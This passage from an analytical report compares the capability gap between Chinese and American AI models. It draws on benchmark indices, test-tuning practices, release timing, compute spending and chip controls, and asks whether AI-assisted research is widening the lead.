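Ihle's results suggest that some Chinese developers have tuned their models to published questions, perhaps unintentionally. The practice is not limited to China. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says many companies buy training data for the tests on which they are behind, and calls this kind of subtle tuning the industry standard. It expects GLM-5.3 to be narrower in its abilities than the best American models, so a good overall score could hide weaknesses. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, likewise treats an open-weight model's benchmark scores as an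 upper limit on its ability.

Artificial Analysis changed its index shortly before the November scores. Version 5, launched on 27 October, had two new tests and three upgraded ones, and was the first version to use mostly private data (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A larger share of private tests could widen the measured gap between two models even if neither model changed. For example, if a Chinese model is five points behind on public tests and 25 points behind on private ones, the gap is 15 points when each kind makes up half of the index and 19 points when private tests make up 70 per cent.

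Version 5 also gives 15 per cent of the weight to a test of factual knowledge, a third of which rewards avoiding false answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Tom's Hardware says Chinese models fell slightly further behind on such tests.

So comparing November with July doesn't show how much the gap grew. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, stopped using the index in November because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now includes a separate Progress Index that tracks countries over time, which should eventually help.

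Unreleased models can also make the gap look smaller than it is. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That suggests a lag of about two and a half months. But Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview in February, and the commenter thinks that counting it makes the true lag about six months. ChinaTalk makes a smaller correction of two months, partly because Chinese developers tend to release their models as soon as they can.

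### Gaps in points

The same time lag now means a larger capability gap. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. A developer seven months behind trails by 3.5 points at the slower rate and about eight at the faster one.

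Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and leading models from January to May 2026 at eight points, with a 90 per cent interval of seven to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month lag under the stricter rule than to the four-month one.

This table compares Chinese and American models using the individual scores that Epoch AI published in May. Each gap is the difference in score between the best models the two countries had released by the date shown.

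| Date | What happened | Best Chinese score | Best American score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek released V3.2 | 146.5 | 153.5 | 7.0 |
| 27 January 2026 | Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro | 148.2 | 157.7 | 9.5 |
| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 157.7 | 6.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro | 151.6 | 159.4 | 7.8 |

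Chinese releases narrowed the gap and American ones widened it, with no clear trend over these five months. The last two rows also show that the two measures can change by very different proportions. Between 20 and 23 April, the time lag grew by three days, from about five months, while the capability gap grew by a quarter.

The frontier then seems to have sped up. According to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, almost 15 points above the April leader. The earlier trend would have added about eight points in those seven months. To keep the gap below ten points, a Chinese developer would have needed a score of about 164, which means improving on Kimi K2.6 about one and a half times as fast as the frontier's earlier trend. Chinese models may not have improved that quickly, so the capability gap probably did widen in November.

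But this depends on one new model's score, and Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals for individual models are more than ten points wide. Globaia itself asks whether the November jump was a one-off or the start of a faster rise.

Raschka's early-December figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is compatible with a wider gap in capability, since a follower can be only three months behind a leader that has just made a large advance. But it makes a nine-month lag look unlikely, at least for the best Chinese model on public scores.

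### Changes of leader in the United States

If self-improvement were already letting one developer pull away, its American rivals should be falling behind as well as its Chinese ones. But first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has changed hands often. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

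Google took first place from OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and lost it 23 days later. It regained first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and lost it after 14 days. The margins were tiny. GPT-5.2 Pro, which ended Google's first lead, was 0.7 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

On 23 April, OpenAI's best model was 2.7 points ahead of Google's, 3.2 ahead of Anthropic's and 4.2 ahead of Meta's. At the frontier's usual pace, those gaps equal two to four months of progress. The ranking covers only released models, so it leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two weeks earlier and given to about forty partners. Anthropic may therefore have been ahead of OpenAI.

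The companies were similarly close on other tests. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, the day after version 5 of the index came out, and Anthropic retook it with Fable 5.2 before the end of November.

Frequent changes of leader are weaker evidence of an even race than they seem, because companies now release models so often. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only seven weeks after GPT-5.4. Suppose company A's research is always one month ahead of company B's, each releases a model every four months, and B's releases come halfway between A's. B would take first place with every release, because its new model would be a month better than A's two-month-old one. A would retake first place two months later, so the companies would look equal on a public leaderboard.

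A constant one-month lead, however, would hardly support the idea that the leader pulls away. If A's lead grew to more than two months, A would stay first even after B's releases. A sign of a self-reinforcing lead would therefore be one company staying first through several rounds of its rivals' releases. By the end of November, Fable 5.2 had been out for a few weeks at most.

### Explaining a wider gap with China

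Even if the gap with China did widen in late 2026, AI-assisted research is only one of several possible causes. Tom's Hardware attributes the widening to tighter chip controls and the crackdown on distillation, but both came too late to explain most of the November scores. The American rule on chips rented abroad dates from 16 November, and any model that was public by the end of that month had almost certainly finished training before the rule. Anthropic described its new defences against distillation in October, which left little time for them to affect those models. The effects of both measures should show in models that Chinese developers release in 2027.

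Older chip controls could have contributed, because their effects grow as American companies install better chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will run AI models about one twenty-fifth as fast as Nvidia's Rubin chip, based on the makers' specifications.

Money may matter more than any single rule. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, expects China's AI industry to stay unprofitable until perhaps 2030 because of a price war among more than 1,100 language models. Chinese companies also have fewer staff. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, according to Qian.

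A constant disadvantage in money or staff would explain why Chinese models lag, but not why the gap would grow. For the gap to grow, either the disadvantage must grow or a lag of the same number of months must correspond to more points. The American share of new AI compute has risen since 2024, which is some evidence that Chinese developers' disadvantage in chips is growing.

The dates fit poorly with the argument that AI-assisted research widened the gap. METR thinks Anthropic's progress sped up from about October 2025 and that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. If that acceleration had been widening the gap with China, the gap should have grown in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag did grow by a month, but the LiveBench gap reported by Bloomberg shrank from 15 to 9 per cent by May, and Kimi K3 was within three points of the best American model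 on the Artificial Analysis index in July. The clearest widening came only after Artificial Analysis changed its tests.

Copying could have hidden the effect of AI-assisted research on the gap. The Chinese distillation that Anthropic detected was heaviest between May and July, and if American companies sped up while Chinese ones copied more, the lag could have stayed about the same. The published scores fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with AI-assisted research having made no difference to the gap.

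Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Google avoids some of these difficulties. None of the three is subject to export controls, and all have far more compute than any Chinese developer. But if AI speeds up research at all three by about the same amount, they will stay close together while pulling ahead of Chinese developers, and extra chips would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to know how fast each company's models were improving and how much of that came from compute. So far, METR has had the access to do this only at Anthropic.
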